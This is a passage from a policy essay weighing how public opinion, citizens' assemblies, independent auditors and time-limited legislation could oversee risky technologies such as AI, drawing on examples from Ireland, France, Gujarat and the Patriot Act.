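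The advantage depends on how far people make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 experts and 100 citizens each estimate a risk, and an expert is typically off by 10 points and a citizen by 20. If the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.8, their average is typically off by about 9 points. If the citizens' errors have a correlation of 0.1, their average is typically off by 6.6 points, so the citizens do better. But if the citizens have all watched the same news reports and the correlation rises to 0.3, their average is off by about 11 points and the experts do better.

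Public opinion has a mixed record. Cremer and Kemp cite evidence that democracies prevent famines, though not malnutrition, and are less likely to go to war. Voters can see a famine and hold the government accountable at the next election. Existential risks are harder to see, and no election would follow an existential catastrophe.

Cremer and Kemp also say that there is little public support for using nuclear weapons, but that depends on the question asked. In a 2017 survey experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, most Americans approved of a nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. A public that worries about its own safety may accept enormous risks to people abroad, so control by one country's voters is not the same as control by everyone affected.

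The public can also be too cautious. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that many people make this complaint about nuclear power and genetically modified organisms. Such caution is a problem for the strategy when it delays a protective technology, such as nuclear plants that can supply low-emission power but that voters do not want nearby.

*Citizens' assemblies* give people time and expert advice before they decide. Kemp suggests that citizen juries, briefed by experts, should have a say in decisions that companies now make alone. In 2016 and 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens heard evidence on abortion and recommended a much more liberal law. In a 2018 referendum, about 66 per cent of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. A small assembly can therefore anticipate what the wider public will accept. The Irish case does not show whether citizens would judge a technical risk correctly.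 Those who choose the experts can also influence the result.

Assemblies are also slow. France's 150-member climate assembly took about nine months to produce 149 proposals, and the government weakened or rejected many of them. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones in hacking, so an assembly that started work when a new capability appeared might report after anyone could download a model with that capability. Assemblies would be more useful for deciding in advance which risks are acceptable and who may take them.

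*Outside auditors* can work faster, but much depends on who pays them. The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013). Factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. The auditors became more truthful and the factories reduced their pollution. The White House Accord includes none of these arrangements. Auditing AI would also be harder, because no instrument measures a model's loyalties as reliably as a sensor measures smoke.

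*Legislation* gives auditors and regulators powers that companies can't withdraw on their own. Legislators have to explain their decisions in public, and voters can replace them. But legislators often know little about the technology and may depend on its developers for advice. A law that takes two years to pass can also be out of date when it comes into force.

Governments can combine speed with accountability by letting officials restrict a technology at once, on condition that the restriction lapses after a few months unless the legislature votes to renew it. Congress gave some Patriot Act powers similar expiry dates, but it repeatedly renewed several of those powers, including the one that the National Security Agency had used to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. That power lapsed in March 2020, more than 18 years after the act became law.
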